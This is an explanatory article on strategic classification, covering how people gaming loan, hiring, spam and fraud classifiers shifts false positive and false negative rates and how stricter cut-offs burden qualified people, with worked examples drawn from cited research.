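# How gaming by the people being judged changes the errors a classifier makes

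## Classifiers, their two kinds of error, and people who respond to them

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into groups, usually two, using recorded facts about each case. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to pick applicants for interview, and tax and benefit offices use them to choose which claims to investigate for fraud. The people a classifier judges often know something about how it works, and some act on that knowledge. They open another credit card before applying for a mortgage, memorise answers to stock interview questions, or split one large payment into several small ones. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects respond to them in their own interest.

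Researchers usually measure a classifier by its accuracy, the share of all its decisions that turn out right. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, even though different mistakes harm different people. Lending to someone who defaults costs the bank money, while turning away someone who would have repaid denies that person a loan.

### A cut-off and its errors

Suppose a lender combines an applicant's income, debts and payment history into a single score and grants a loan to everyone who scores 650 or more. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, call this kind of yes-or-no rule a threshold classifier, and 650 is its threshold, or cut-off. The score stands in for whether the applicant will repay, which the lender cannot know when it decides. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic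 Classification*, give this as the reason a lender needs a classification rule.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply. Of these, 700 are qualified, meaning that they would repay, and 300 are unqualified. A positive is an accepted applicant and a negative is a rejected one, and each is true or false according to whether the decision fits the facts. With made-up but plausible figures, the lender's results might look like this:

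| | Accepted (positive) | Rejected (negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified (700) | 560 true positives | 140 false negatives |
| Unqualified (300) | 60 false positives | 240 true negatives |

Three ratios summarise the table. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the rule accepts, here 60 out of 300, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom it rejects, here 140 out of 700, also 20%. Precision is the share of accepted people who are qualified, here 560 out of 620, or about 90%. Precision depends on who applies as well as on the rule. If the lender had the same error rates but 300 qualified and 700 unqualified applicants, it would accept 240 qualified and 140 unqualified people, and its precision would drop to 63%.

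Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a cut-off of 680, the lender might accept 490 qualified applicants and 30 unqualified ones, which would halve the false positive rate to 10% but raise the false negative rate to 30%. To lower both rates at once, the lender needs better information about the applicants.

Suppose the cut-off is back at 650, but people now respond to it: 90 of the rejected unqualified applicants and 70 of the rejected qualified ones raise their scores past 650 without becoming any better able to repay. False positives rise from 60 to 150, and false negatives fall from 140 to 70. The false positive rate is now 50%, the false negative rate 10%, and precision about 81%. Yet total mistakes rise only from 200 to 220 and accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, so someone who watched accuracy alone would conclude that very little had changed.

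### Selection rules and detection rules

The lender's rule is a selection rule, a classifier that grants something people want. Hiring screens and university admissions are also selection rules, and for all of them "positive" means accepted. A detection rule is a classifier that flags something people want to hide, such as fraud or spam, and there "positive" means flagged. A false positive is then an innocent person flagged, and a false negative is a guilty case missed.

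Error rates are calculated the same way in both settings, but loan applicants want a positive classification and fraudsters want a negative one. If a selection rule stays fixed, successful gaming moves people from rejected to accepted. An unqualified person who makes that move becomes a false positive, and a qualified person who makes it stops being a false negative. If a detection rule stays fixed, successful gaming moves people from flagged to unflagged. A guilty person who makes that move becomes a false negative, and an innocent person who makes it stops being a false positive. Gaming therefore makes a fixed rule more lenient in either setting. When the institution responds by tightening the rule, it rejects more qualified people or accuses more innocent ones.

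Papers differ in which class they call positive, so a claim such as "gaming raises false positives" can hold in one paper and fail in another. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, write about spam and call a malicious message positive. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, write mainly about people seeking admission to something, and use the positive label for those who are accepted.

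Dalvi and colleagues tested how evasion changes a spam filter's error rates. They trained a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word in a message, on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. On unaltered mail, the filter missed 94 spam messages and flagged two legitimate ones, a false negative rate of 19.5% and a false positive rate below 0.1%. They then simulated a spammer who knew how the filter worked and could add up to 20 innocent-looking words to each message. The filter missed all 481 spam messages and still flagged two legitimate ones, so its precision, the share of flagged messages that were spam, fell from over 99% to zero. A simulated spammer who could only swap words for synonyms got 408 messages through.

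The number of false positives could not change in this experiment, because the model lets only spammers alter their messages and the filter had not yet reacted. The result is also close to a worst case, because the spammer knew the filter completely. It still shows the direction of the effect clearly, since all of the added errors were false negatives.

### Gaming and improvement

Some people respond to a rule by improving, which means changing the fact the rule is meant to track. An applicant who pays off her debts, for example, may raise both her score and her chance of repaying. Others game the rule, which means changing its inputs without changing that fact. In a survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) gives opening more credit cards as an example of gaming, since the extra cards don't make a person more creditworthy.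 In admissions, she contrasts a pupil who switches schools to get a better class rank with one who studies more.

Accepting a person who gamed their way past the cut-off is a false positive, because they are still unqualified. If they passed by improving instead, accepting them is a true positive, and the rule has done some good by encouraging them to improve.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, put the distinction in terms of cause and effect. Their example is a software company whose hiring classifier gives credit for contributions to open-source projects. Candidates notice and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, this is improvement. If skilled engineers merely happen to contribute more, then extra contributions raise the score and leave the skill where it was, which is gaming. The company's records would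 show the same correlation in either case. Formally, they define the improvement that a rule *f* brings about as

I(*f*) = (average of *Y* after people respond to *f*) − (average of *Y* before),

where *Y* is the quality the institution cares about. They say that a rule incentivises improvement if I(*f*) is above zero and gaming otherwise. For counting errors this average is too coarse, because it can be positive while a large minority games, and they also define a version for people with a given set of features.

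Miller and colleagues show that a rule can be safe from gaming even if it relies on symptoms rather than causes. A test score does not cause skill, but a rule based on the score alone will still make people practise if practising takes less effort than raising the score without gaining skill. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) reports that earlier work found a rule can induce improvement only where some way of improving gains more for the same effort than every way of gaming. According to the paper, the more realistic situation is that no way of improving meets this condition.

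Test preparation can be hard to classify as improvement or gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, borrow a list from the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who sorted teachers' responses to high-stakes tests into seven types: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of testing hope for the first three, and nobody defends cheating, but reallocation, alignment and coaching are harder to judge. Reallocation means moving lesson time towards what the test covers. A class that spends an extra month on fractions because they come up every year does learn fractions. Whether that counts as improvement depends on what the institution says the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure fractions, that is improvement. If it is meant to measure mathematics,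 and the month came out of geometry, the score overstates the students' improvement, and part of the gain is gaming.

Kleinberg and Raghavan mention another awkward case, from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. Some child-welfare offices use a risk tool, a detection rule whose inputs include a family's past use of public services such as food stamps. Eubanks argues that families may stop using these services for fear of a high-risk label. This is gaming by the definition above, since it lowers the score without making any child safer, and it may well leave the child worse off. But it is hard to see the parents as cheats, and if they were never a danger to the child, their gaming prevents a false positive.

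Miller and colleagues concede that the two words carry a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. The causal definition is still the useful one for counting errors, as long as "gaming" is not taken to imply blame. It covers both lies and legal manoeuvres, so it is broader than the definition used by Hardt and colleagues, who limit the word to methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules".

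### From Goodhart's law to strategic classification

The idea that a decision rule loses predictive power as people adapt to it is older than machine learning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The American social scientist Donald Campbell had by then made the similar point that the more heavily decisions rely on a social statistic, the more people will corrupt it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) cites Goodhart's and Campbell's laws, along with the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's popular wording, "Once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

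Goodhart's law describes an overall loss of predictive power, but doesn't specify which errors become more common. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) lists consumer credit scoring among the uses of machine learning that come into tension with the law, but also shows that the loss is not inevitable. In the simplest version of its model, everyone faces the same costs and inflates the published measures by the same amount. The statistician can therefore subtract the inflation and predict as well as before, though people still pay for manipulation that gains them nothing.

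Computer scientists came to the problem through spam. Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary for whom each change to a message is a burden, and who stops when the burden outweighs the gain. They also built a filter that accounted for the spammer's best move. Against the added words described earlier, it missed 93 spam messages, compared with 481 for the ordinary filter, and flagged no legitimate mail. The defence did not harm innocent senders here because a spammer would hardly send a message unaltered, so a message that looked like undisguised spam was probably legitimate. That inference holds only while the assumptions about the spammer built into the filter are right. When the two sides played repeatedly, with the spammer adding words each time, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels.

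Some later models assumed that both sides choose at the same moment, and some assumed an opponent who wants to do the filter as much harm as possible. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, objected that spammers can probe a filter before they write, and that fraudsters want profit rather than the provider's failure. In their model, the filter's owner first commits to a filter and discloses it, and the senders then respond. Economists call this order of play a Stackelberg game. One of the paper's examples is a card fraudster who changes how much he spends, and at which types of business, to avoid triggering an alert.

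Hardt and colleagues, in a paper usually dated to 2016, applied the same order of play to a setting where many of the people who respond deserve to be accepted. Their opening example is a school that learns that the number of books in a household predicts a child's success. Once parents find out, they can fill an attic with unread books. In the model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant then changes his input if acceptance is worth more to him than the change costs. Contestant is not an adversary, since both sides benefit when a good college admits a good student.

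Papers differ on who began the study of strategic classification. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) credits Brückner and Scheffer together with Hardt and colleagues. Shen and colleagues credit only the 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues with introducing self-interested subjects, and describe those in earlier work as adversaries indifferent to the label they receive. That description is wrong for at least the 2004 spam paper, whose spammer gains only when a spam message passes as legitimate. The 2016 paper's novelty was the applicant with a good claim to a favorable label. Even so, the first experiment in this literature about applicants tested a detection rule, because Hardt and colleagues used reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam.

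Two features of their game shaped much of what followed. First, Jury's decision is right or wrong according to the truth about Contestant's original input, so every change Contestant makes counts as gaming and none as real improvement. Second, Jury's payoff is accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally, whereas Dalvi and colleagues had weighted blocking a legitimate message 10, 100 or 1,000 times as heavily as letting spam through. Jury will therefore turn away 100 qualified applicants if that keeps out 101 unqualified ones.

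## Models in which everyone can game equally well

In the simplest models, gaming is equally hard for everyone, and everyone fully knows the rule. Real applicants differ in both respects, but ignoring those differences makes it easier to separate the errors caused by gaming from those caused by the institution's defence against it.

### The standard model

Most papers start from the game between Jury and Contestant that Hardt and colleagues introduced. Each person has features *x*, the facts the institution can see, and a label *y*, which is 1 if the person is qualified and 0 if not. The institution publishes a classifier *f*, where *f*(*x*) = 1 means acceptance. A person can then change their features from *x* to *x′* at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*), counted in units of what acceptance is worth. In the notation of *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, someone who does this ends up with

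*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*).

The person's best response, written Δ(*x*), is the choice of *x′* that makes this difference as large as possible. People whom the classifier already accepts leave their features alone. Everyone else looks for the cheapest change that would get them in, and makes it if it costs no more than acceptance is worth. (Hardt and colleagues score acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so in their version getting in is worth 2 and Contestant moves only if the cost is below 2.)

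The institution chooses *f* to maximise its accuracy after people have responded, which is the probability

P(*f*(Δ(*x*)) = *y*).

The label *y* stays the same when *x* changes.

Best responses become hard to follow when there are dozens of features, so much of the theory reduces the features to a single score. Hardt and colleagues do this by assuming separable costs, of the form *c*(*x*, *x′*) = max{0, *c*₂(*x′*) − *c*₁(*x*)}. In their example of books in the home, moving from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books. The best rule under separable costs is always a cut-off, but *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the assumption "strong and somewhat unrealistic". Hardt and colleagues show that for general costs no efficient algorithm can reliably come close to the best rule, unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026),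 which uses the same game, shows that even a locally optimal rule is hard to compute in general. The results below mostly concern a single score with a cut-off, where these difficulties disappear.

### Moves between the cells of the error table

Gaming makes a fixed rule more lenient, and tightening the rule has the opposite effect. That gives four possible moves for a selection rule and four for a detection rule:

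| | People game a fixed rule | The institution tightens the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule, unqualified person | true negative → false positive | false positive → true negative |
| Selection rule, qualified person | false negative → true positive | true positive → false negative |
| Detection rule, guilty person | true positive → false negative | false negative → true positive |
| Detection rule, innocent person | false positive → true negative | true negative → false positive |

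In each row, tightening the cut-off reverses the change that gaming makes, but not necessarily for the same people. An unqualified applicant may game her way in, and the stricter cut-off may then reject a qualified applicant who has never gamed.

In another invented case, half of 1,000 loan applicants are qualified. Before anyone games, the rule accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and rejects 80% of the unqualified ones. Then 80 of the rejected unqualified applicants and 50 of the rejected qualified ones game their way past the cut-off.

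| | Before gaming | After gaming |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 450 |
| False negatives | 100 | 50 |
| False positives | 100 | 180 |
| True negatives | 400 | 320 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 36% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 10% |

Accuracy again falls only slightly, because the 50 corrected false negatives offset most of the 80 new false positives. In general, gaming against a fixed rule lowers accuracy only if more unqualified than qualified people cross the cut-off. If the cut-off was too strict to begin with, most people just below it may be qualified, in which case gaming raises accuracy.

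Whether gaming hurts an institution depends on how bad each kind of error is for it. Suppose a default costs the lender five times as much as losing a good customer. If a lost customer counts as one unit, gaming raises the lender's losses from errors from 600 units to 950, or by 58%. Now suppose a charity uses the same rule to hand out emergency grants, and considers turning away someone in need five times as bad as paying someone who isn't. Gaming lowers its losses from 600 to 430. The charity is better off allowing the gaming, although the 50 people in need who gamed had to go to the trouble of doing so to get grants they should have received anyway.

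### The effective cut-off

Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, prove a lemma that makes gaming against a cut-off much easier to analyse. Let θ be the posted cut-off, let *B* be the most that anyone will spend on gaming, and suppose that a bigger change to the score always costs more. Call the score a person would have without gaming their honest score. The lemma shows that the institution makes exactly the same decisions as it would if nobody gamed and the cut-off were

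θ′ = the lowest score *x* for which *c*(*x*, θ) ≤ *B*.

This θ′ is the effective cut-off. People at or above θ have no reason to move. Those below θ who can reach it move up to exactly θ, because going further would take more effort and gain them nothing. If someone at a given score can reach θ, so can everyone between that score and θ, since they have less far to go. The rule therefore accepts exactly the people with honest scores of at least θ′.

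The gap between θ and θ′ is people's reach. If the cost of gaming depends only on how far a person moves the score, reach is the same at every cut-off, and gaming has the same effect on decisions as lowering the cut-off by that amount. The institution can undo this effect by raising the posted cut-off by the same amount. In the loan example, if all 1,000 applicants have the same reach, the lender can return to 400 true positives, 100 false negatives, 100 false positives and 400 true negatives. Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician, who subtracts the inflation everyone has added, relies on the same idea.

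Suppose that honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that only applicants with honest scores of 60 or above are qualified, and that everyone can raise their score by up to 10 points through gaming. A cut-off of 60 would make no mistakes if nobody gamed, but gaming lowers the effective cut-off to 50. The rule then wrongly admits the 10% of applicants whose honest scores are between 50 and 60.

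Now the institution posts a cut-off of 70. The effective cut-off is 60, so the rule again makes no mistakes. Someone with an honest score of 58 could reach only 68, so she doesn't try. Everyone with an honest score between 60 and 70 is qualified but has to game to get in, and they make up a quarter of all qualified people. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a similar example, in which raising a cut-off from 50 to 52 restores perfect accuracy. In both cases, perfect accuracy depends on the qualified people near the cut-off knowing that they must game and being willing to do it.

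The same reasoning works in reverse for a detection rule. Suppose that a tax office investigates everyone with a risk score of 60 or more, that exactly these people are guilty, and that everyone can lower their score by up to 10 points. Guilty people from 60 to 70 can get below the cut-off, so the effective cut-off becomes 70. To catch them, the office must start investigating at 50. Innocent people from 50 to 60 must then lower their scores too, or face an investigation. They may not do this, since people who have done nothing wrong have little reason to study how the office picks its cases. If none of them do, the office wrongly flags a sixth of all innocent people.

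### More accuracy, more social burden

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* measures what qualified people must pay. A person's individual burden is the lowest cost at which they could get accepted, which is zero if the rule would accept them as they are. The social burden is the average of this over qualified people:

B₊(*f*) = E[ min *c*(*x*, *x′*) over all *x′* with *f*(*x′*) = 1 | *y* = 1 ].

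The measure includes people who would rather stay rejected than pay so much. It leaves out whatever unqualified people spend.

In the example with evenly spread scores, suppose that each point costs a tenth of what acceptance is worth, which gives everyone a reach of 10. Various posted cut-offs then have these results, with errors as shares of all applicants:

| Posted cut-off | Effective cut-off | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people rejected | Accuracy | Social burden |
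|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0 |
| 65 | 55 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0.03 |
| 70 | 60 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.13 |
| 75 | 65 | 0% | 5% | 95% | 0.28 |
| 80 | 70 | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.50 |

Cut-offs of 60 and 80 are equally accurate, but every error at 60 is a false positive and every error at 80 is a false negative. Estornell and colleagues compare a cut-off that would separate honest scores perfectly with a stricter one. They prove that the stricter one is at least as accurate under gaming if the share of people who could game their way past the first cut-off, plus the share who could game their way past the second, is at least as large as the share whose honest scores lie between the two. In this example, the condition holds for every cut-off from 60 to 80, including those that turn away many qualified people.

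Accuracy and burden rise together between 60 and 70. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* proves that this happens under fairly general conditions. Its theorem uses the outcome likelihood ℓ(*x*), the probability that a person with features *x* is qualified. Everyone's likelihood must be above zero, and costs must be "outcome monotonic", meaning that moving to features with the same or a lower likelihood is free, while moving to a higher likelihood has a cost that grows with the gap between the two likelihoods. When nobody games, the most accurate cut-off on likelihood is τ₀ = 0.5. Any cut-off τ that is more accurate than τ₀ under gaming also has a higher social burden.

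The first of the proof's three steps shows that the proof needs to consider only cut-offs. Whatever rule the institution publishes, people who game choose the acceptable features that are easiest to obtain, which are those with the lowest likelihood. The rule therefore has the same effect as a cut-off at that likelihood.

Only a higher cut-off can improve on τ₀. Lowering the cut-off below 0.5 can't raise accuracy, because each additional person it lets in is more likely to be unqualified than qualified.

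Finally, raising the cut-off makes acceptance no cheaper for anyone. If accuracy has changed, some people have lost their place, and for them acceptance has become more expensive. Since everyone has some chance of being qualified, some of these people are qualified, and the average burden on qualified people goes up. (The example with evenly spread scores breaks the condition that everyone's likelihood is above zero, but it follows the same pattern.)

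As the cut-off rises, accuracy climbs to a peak at some τ* and then falls, while the burden never goes down. Only cut-offs between τ₀ and τ* are therefore worth considering, because going above τ* burdens qualified people more without making the institution more accurate. Within that range, the burden added by a given gain in accuracy can vary a great deal. In the table, moving from 60 to 65 removes half of the false positives and adds 0.03 to the burden. Moving from 65 to 70 removes the other half but adds three times as much burden.

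*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* argues that most institutions should choose something between a strict cut-off and ignoring gaming altogether. One of its examples is an aid organisation that decides where to send help after a disaster. A strict cut-off could exclude the people who need help most, because they may find it very hard to change what the organisation sees. But ignoring gaming could lead to false positives, which use up supplies that others need.

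The paper also shows that a compromise is possible if the institution doesn't commit to its cut-off in advance, and instead picks the best one for the scores people have already submitted. A cut-off and a set of scores form a Nash equilibrium when the institution has no reason to change the cut-off and people have no reason to change their scores. The equilibrium cut-offs form a range with τ* at the top, which in the example runs from 65 to 70. With a cut-off of 65, the people who game their scores up to exactly 65 have honest scores between 55 and 65. Half of them are qualified, so the institution would gain nothing by moving the cut-off just above 65 to exclude them. It can therefore settle on any cut-off from 65 to 70, and any choice below 70 is easier on qualified people.

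The condition on costs is more restrictive than it may look, because it implies that the cost of a move depends only on the likelihoods at its start and end. No feature can then be easier to game than another for the same gain. Yet the paper illustrates gaming with a social network that ranks pages partly by their number of likes, a useful signal that is easy to inflate. The theorem doesn't cover the obvious defence, which is to give likes less weight. That could make the rule more accurate and also make it easier for good pages with few likes to do well. The trade-off holds for an institution that can only make a given rule stricter, but an institution that can switch to features that are harder to fake may be able to avoid it.

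### Guarding against the wrong amount of gaming

A cut-off of 70 is right only if people have a reach of 10 and use it. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, name the two ways this can go wrong. Over-defence means adjusting a rule to guard against gaming that mostly doesn't happen. Under-defence means guarding against the expected amount of gaming when people game more than that. In a selection rule, over-defence causes false negatives and under-defence causes false positives.

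If nobody games, the cut-off of 70 rejects everyone from 60 to 70, a quarter of all qualified people, whereas a cut-off of 60 would make no mistakes. If people have a reach of 15, the effective cut-off is 55, so the rule still lets in unqualified people from 55 to 60, who make up 5% of all applicants. That is fewer than the 15% it would wrongly admit with a posted cut-off of 60.

Under-defence costs the lender money and benefits unqualified applicants. Over-defence harms qualified applicants, especially those who don't know that others game or who think gaming is wrong. Over-defence is also harder for the lender to notice, because the lender sees which borrowers default but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

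Lv and colleagues trace both problems to psychology. Someone who feels losses more strongly than gains may find the effort of gaming too painful, even when the benefit would outweigh it, and someone who thinks they are far from the cut-off may not try. Both tendencies lead to over-defence. Someone who overestimates a small chance of success, or who is very afraid of narrowly missing out, may game more than the standard model predicts.

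They also prove a lower bound on the damage from over-defence. Let *A* be the people who would game according to the standard model but who don't. Let *d* be the share of *A* for whom the rule's decision depends on whether they game, and let *e* be the rule's error rate on *A* if they all gamed as predicted. The error rate over the whole population is then higher than the institution expected by at least

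P(*A*) × (*d* − 2*e*).

With a posted cut-off of 70 and nobody gaming, *A* is everyone from 60 to 70, or 10% of applicants. The rule rejects all of them but would have accepted them all if they had gamed, so *d* is 1. It would have made no mistakes about them if they had gamed, so *e* is 0. The bound gives an increase of 10 percentage points, which equals the actual increase. With a less accurate rule, *e* is larger and the bound is weaker.

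Their matching result on under-defence is less useful for a single cut-off. It concerns people who were expected to game but overshoot, for instance by moving to 75 when 70 would have been enough. The rule accepts them either way, so overshooting can't change the error rate. The same is true of the linear classifiers that Lv and colleagues use as their example, as long as people overshoot in the direction that raises their score. The harm in the example with a reach of 15 comes from people between 55 and 60, whom the institution expected to stay where they were. The result doesn't cover these people, although they fall under the definition of under-defence.

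Over-defence and under-defence can also occur together. Suppose everyone could game equally well, but only a random half try. A cut-off of 60 wrongly admits 5% of all applicants, and a cut-off of 70 wrongly rejects 5%. A cut-off of 65 wrongly admits 2.5% and wrongly rejects another 2.5%. Every cut-off from 60 to 70 is 95% accurate, so the institution's choice among them affects only the mix of errors. If slightly more than half of people game, the most accurate cut-off is 70, and if slightly less than half do, it is 60. An institution that maximises accuracy could therefore switch from no defence to full defence because of a tiny change in its estimate of how many people game.

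### The case against assuming perfect responses

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that the standard model is a poor guide for institutions because it leads to extreme rules. Hardt also co-wrote the paper that introduced the Jury and Contestant game.

In their main result, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the standard model leads to the highest optimal cut-off among all models of how people behave that meet two conditions. The conditions are that nobody spends more on gaming than acceptance is worth, and that lowering the cut-off never causes an accepted person to be rejected. People who never game meet both conditions, and so do people who game clumsily. Since social burden rises with the cut-off, the standard model also leads to the highest burden.

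The example with evenly spread scores shows why. Nobody with an honest score below 60 can game their way to 70, however they make decisions. Raising the cut-off above 70 keeps out no more unqualified people, and it may keep out qualified ones. The standard model recommends 70, which is the highest cut-off that any model in the class can justify. If people respond less than perfectly, a lower cut-off may be at least as accurate, and it is easier on qualified people.

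The proof assumes that the chance of being qualified rises steadily with the score, and that qualified and unqualified people with the same score respond in the same ways. The second assumption could easily fail. If unqualified people were more likely to game than qualified people with the same score, a cut-off even stricter than the standard model's could be the most accurate.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also argue that the standard model's predictions don't match the data. If everyone responds perfectly to a cut-off of 70, everyone from 60 to 70 moves to exactly 70, so there should be a spike at the cut-off and an empty stretch just below it. They cite a 2003 set of American credit scores, which shows no jump at 620, the score lenders then commonly required for their best rates. Yelp restaurant ratings, which the site rounds to the nearest half star, also show no significant jump at the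 rounding points, even though restaurants can gain customers by posting fake reviews.

For a time, the distribution of scores on New York's high school exit exams jumped at the pass marks because teachers raised scores to just above them while grading. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed its grading procedures. The standard model describes those teachers quite well, since they knew the pass marks and controlled the scores. It doesn't describe the students, who also wanted to pass but had much less control over their scores.

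This evidence counts against perfect responses to a single known cut-off, but it is weaker evidence about how much gaming takes place. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders use different cut-offs and look at more than the credit score, which could smooth out the spikes even if many borrowers game. The distribution would also be smooth if hardly anyone gamed. The researchers have more direct evidence from a field experiment in Kenya, where people's responses varied widely even when they could see exactly how the rule worked.

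Another of their objections concerns institutions that regularly retrain their rules on new data. If everyone responds perfectly, there are cut-offs that retraining leaves unchanged, but no such cut-off exists if even a small random share of people never respond. The people just below the cut-off are then the ones who don't game. If the cut-off is strict, most of them are qualified, so retraining lowers it to let them in. Unqualified people then game their way past the lower cut-off, and later rounds of retraining raise it again.

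In the example where half of people game, the cut-off rises gradually from 60 to about 63, drops back to 60 and then starts rising again. Applicants with the same honest score can therefore get different decisions depending on when they apply. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter swung back and forth in a similar way, although all the spammers in that case responded optimally.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose an alternative model of noisy responses, in which each person sees the cut-off with some random error and responds perfectly to what they see. Some aim too low and are rejected despite their effort, while others aim too high and either do more than they need to or give up. The spike and the empty stretch disappear, and retraining can settle down. If the effort of gaming equals the distance moved, the most accurate cut-off has a strictly lower social burden than in the standard model.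 In their simulations, the burden falls further as responses become noisier. Noise lowers the burden by making the optimal rule more lenient, but social burden counts only the least effort needed to get accepted. It leaves out the effort that qualified people waste by aiming at the wrong score, so a lower burden doesn't necessarily mean that people are better off.

Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that when several accounts of behaviour are plausible, an institution shouldn't choose the one that does the most harm to the people it judges. A strict cut-off protects a lender from perfect gaming only by burdening qualified people, who must game to clear it or be turned away. This weakens the argument that a cautious lender should prepare for perfect gaming because it is the worst case.

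Their result differs from the claim by Lv and colleagues that the standard model can also lead to under-defence. Which one holds depends on whether people ever spend more on gaming than the institution thinks acceptance is worth to them. If they never do, the standard model can only be too strict. But people may overrate their chances, and the institution may underestimate how badly they need the loan. In either case, people will game more than the institution expects, and a cut-off that looked extreme may still let unqualified people in.

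## Models in which some people can game more easily than others

When everyone can raise their score by the same amount, an institution can cancel the effect of gaming by raising its cut-off. This stops working when some people can raise their scores more than others, because a cut-off high enough to keep out unqualified people who game easily also keeps out qualified people who can't game.

### One cut-off and two levels of reach

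Suppose again that honest scores run evenly from 0 to 100 and that people at 60 or above are qualified. This time, half the people at every score have a reach of 10 and the other half can't game at all. If the institution posts a cut-off *t* between 60 and 70, the effective cut-off is *t* − 10 for people with reach and *t* for people without it. The rule wrongly accepts people with reach whose honest scores lie between *t* − 10 and 60, and wrongly rejects people without reach whose scores lie between 60 and *t*. As shares of all applicants,

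false positives = 0.5(70 − *t*)%,

false negatives = 0.5(*t* − 60)%.

These add up to 5% at every cut-off in the range:

| Posted cut-off | Unqualified people accepted (all with reach) | Qualified people rejected (all without reach) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 65 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 70 | 0% | 5% | 5% |

Cut-offs outside the range do worse. At 55 or 75, the rule gets 10% of applicants wrong.

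The totals match those in the earlier case, where everyone could game but only a random half tried. In that case anyone near the cut-off could lose out by chance, whereas now the same people lose out every time they apply somewhere with a similar rule. A cut-off of 70 turns away a quarter of the qualified people who can't game and none of those who can.

The institution would make no mistakes if it could post a cut-off of 70 for people with reach and 60 for everyone else. But it usually can't see who has reach, and if reach is correlated with a trait such as race, the law may forbid separate cut-offs.

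As before, the most accurate cut-off is 70 when more than half of people game. If 30% lack reach, for example, a cut-off of 70 misclassifies only 3% of applicants, but all of them are qualified people who lack reach.

A detection rule has the same problem in reverse. Suppose a tax office wants to catch everyone with an honest risk score of 60 or more, and half of people can lower their scores by up to 10 points. With a cut-off between 50 and 60, the office misses some guilty people who can lower their scores and investigates some innocent people who can't. If innocent people who can lower their scores also do so, the errors again total 5%.

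### Competition for a fixed number of places

Suppose a university has places for only 40% of applicants, which is also the share who are qualified. If half the applicants can game, 45% could reach a cut-off of 60, so competition pushes the cut-off up until only 40% can reach it. A cut-off of *t* lets in (105 − *t*)% of applicants, so the cut-off settles at 65.

Out of every 1,000 applicants, 25 unqualified people with reach now hold places that would otherwise have gone to 25 qualified people without it. By contrast, an unqualified borrower who gamed their way in in the earlier loan example cost the lender money but did not displace other applicants, as long as the lender kept its cut-off unchanged.

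Displacement depends on unequal ability to game. *Strategic Ranking* (2021) proves that if gaming is equally hard for all applicants, they finish in the order in which they started. If it is worthwhile for one applicant to raise their score to some level, it is worthwhile for anyone who started higher to finish at least as high. If everyone in the example had a reach of 10, the cut-off would settle at 70 and the same 40% would get in, but much effort would be wasted.

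Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, call it a "very strong" assumption that everyone finds gaming equally hard, since richer students can more easily pay for tutoring. In their model, applicants differ in their starting scores and in how hard they find it to change them. Each year's applicants respond to last year's cut-off, and the college then sets a new one that fills its places. The cut-off can swing from year to year, but they prove that it settles if applicants' results contain enough random noise, as when a student can choose how long to study but not exactly what mark to get. Without that noise, some groups of applicants have no stable cut-off.

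They connect the model to American admissions, where the 75th percentile maths SAT score among students accepted at leading colleges rose steadily between 1986 and 2003. Gaming under competition would produce such a rise, but so would better teaching or a larger pool of strong applicants.

### Errors that favour the advantaged group

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that the pattern in the worked example holds much more widely. They divide applicants into an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B, with scores from 0 to 1. Raising a score from *x* to *y* costs *c*_A(*y*) − *c*_A(*x*) in group A and *c*_B(*y*) − *c*_B(*x*) in group B, and acceptance is worth 1. For every such change,

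*c*_A(*y*) − *c*_A(*x*) ≤ *c*_B(*y*) − *c*_B(*x*).

These costs include time, information and the hardship an expense causes. A test preparation course may have the same price for everyone but cause more hardship for a poor family.

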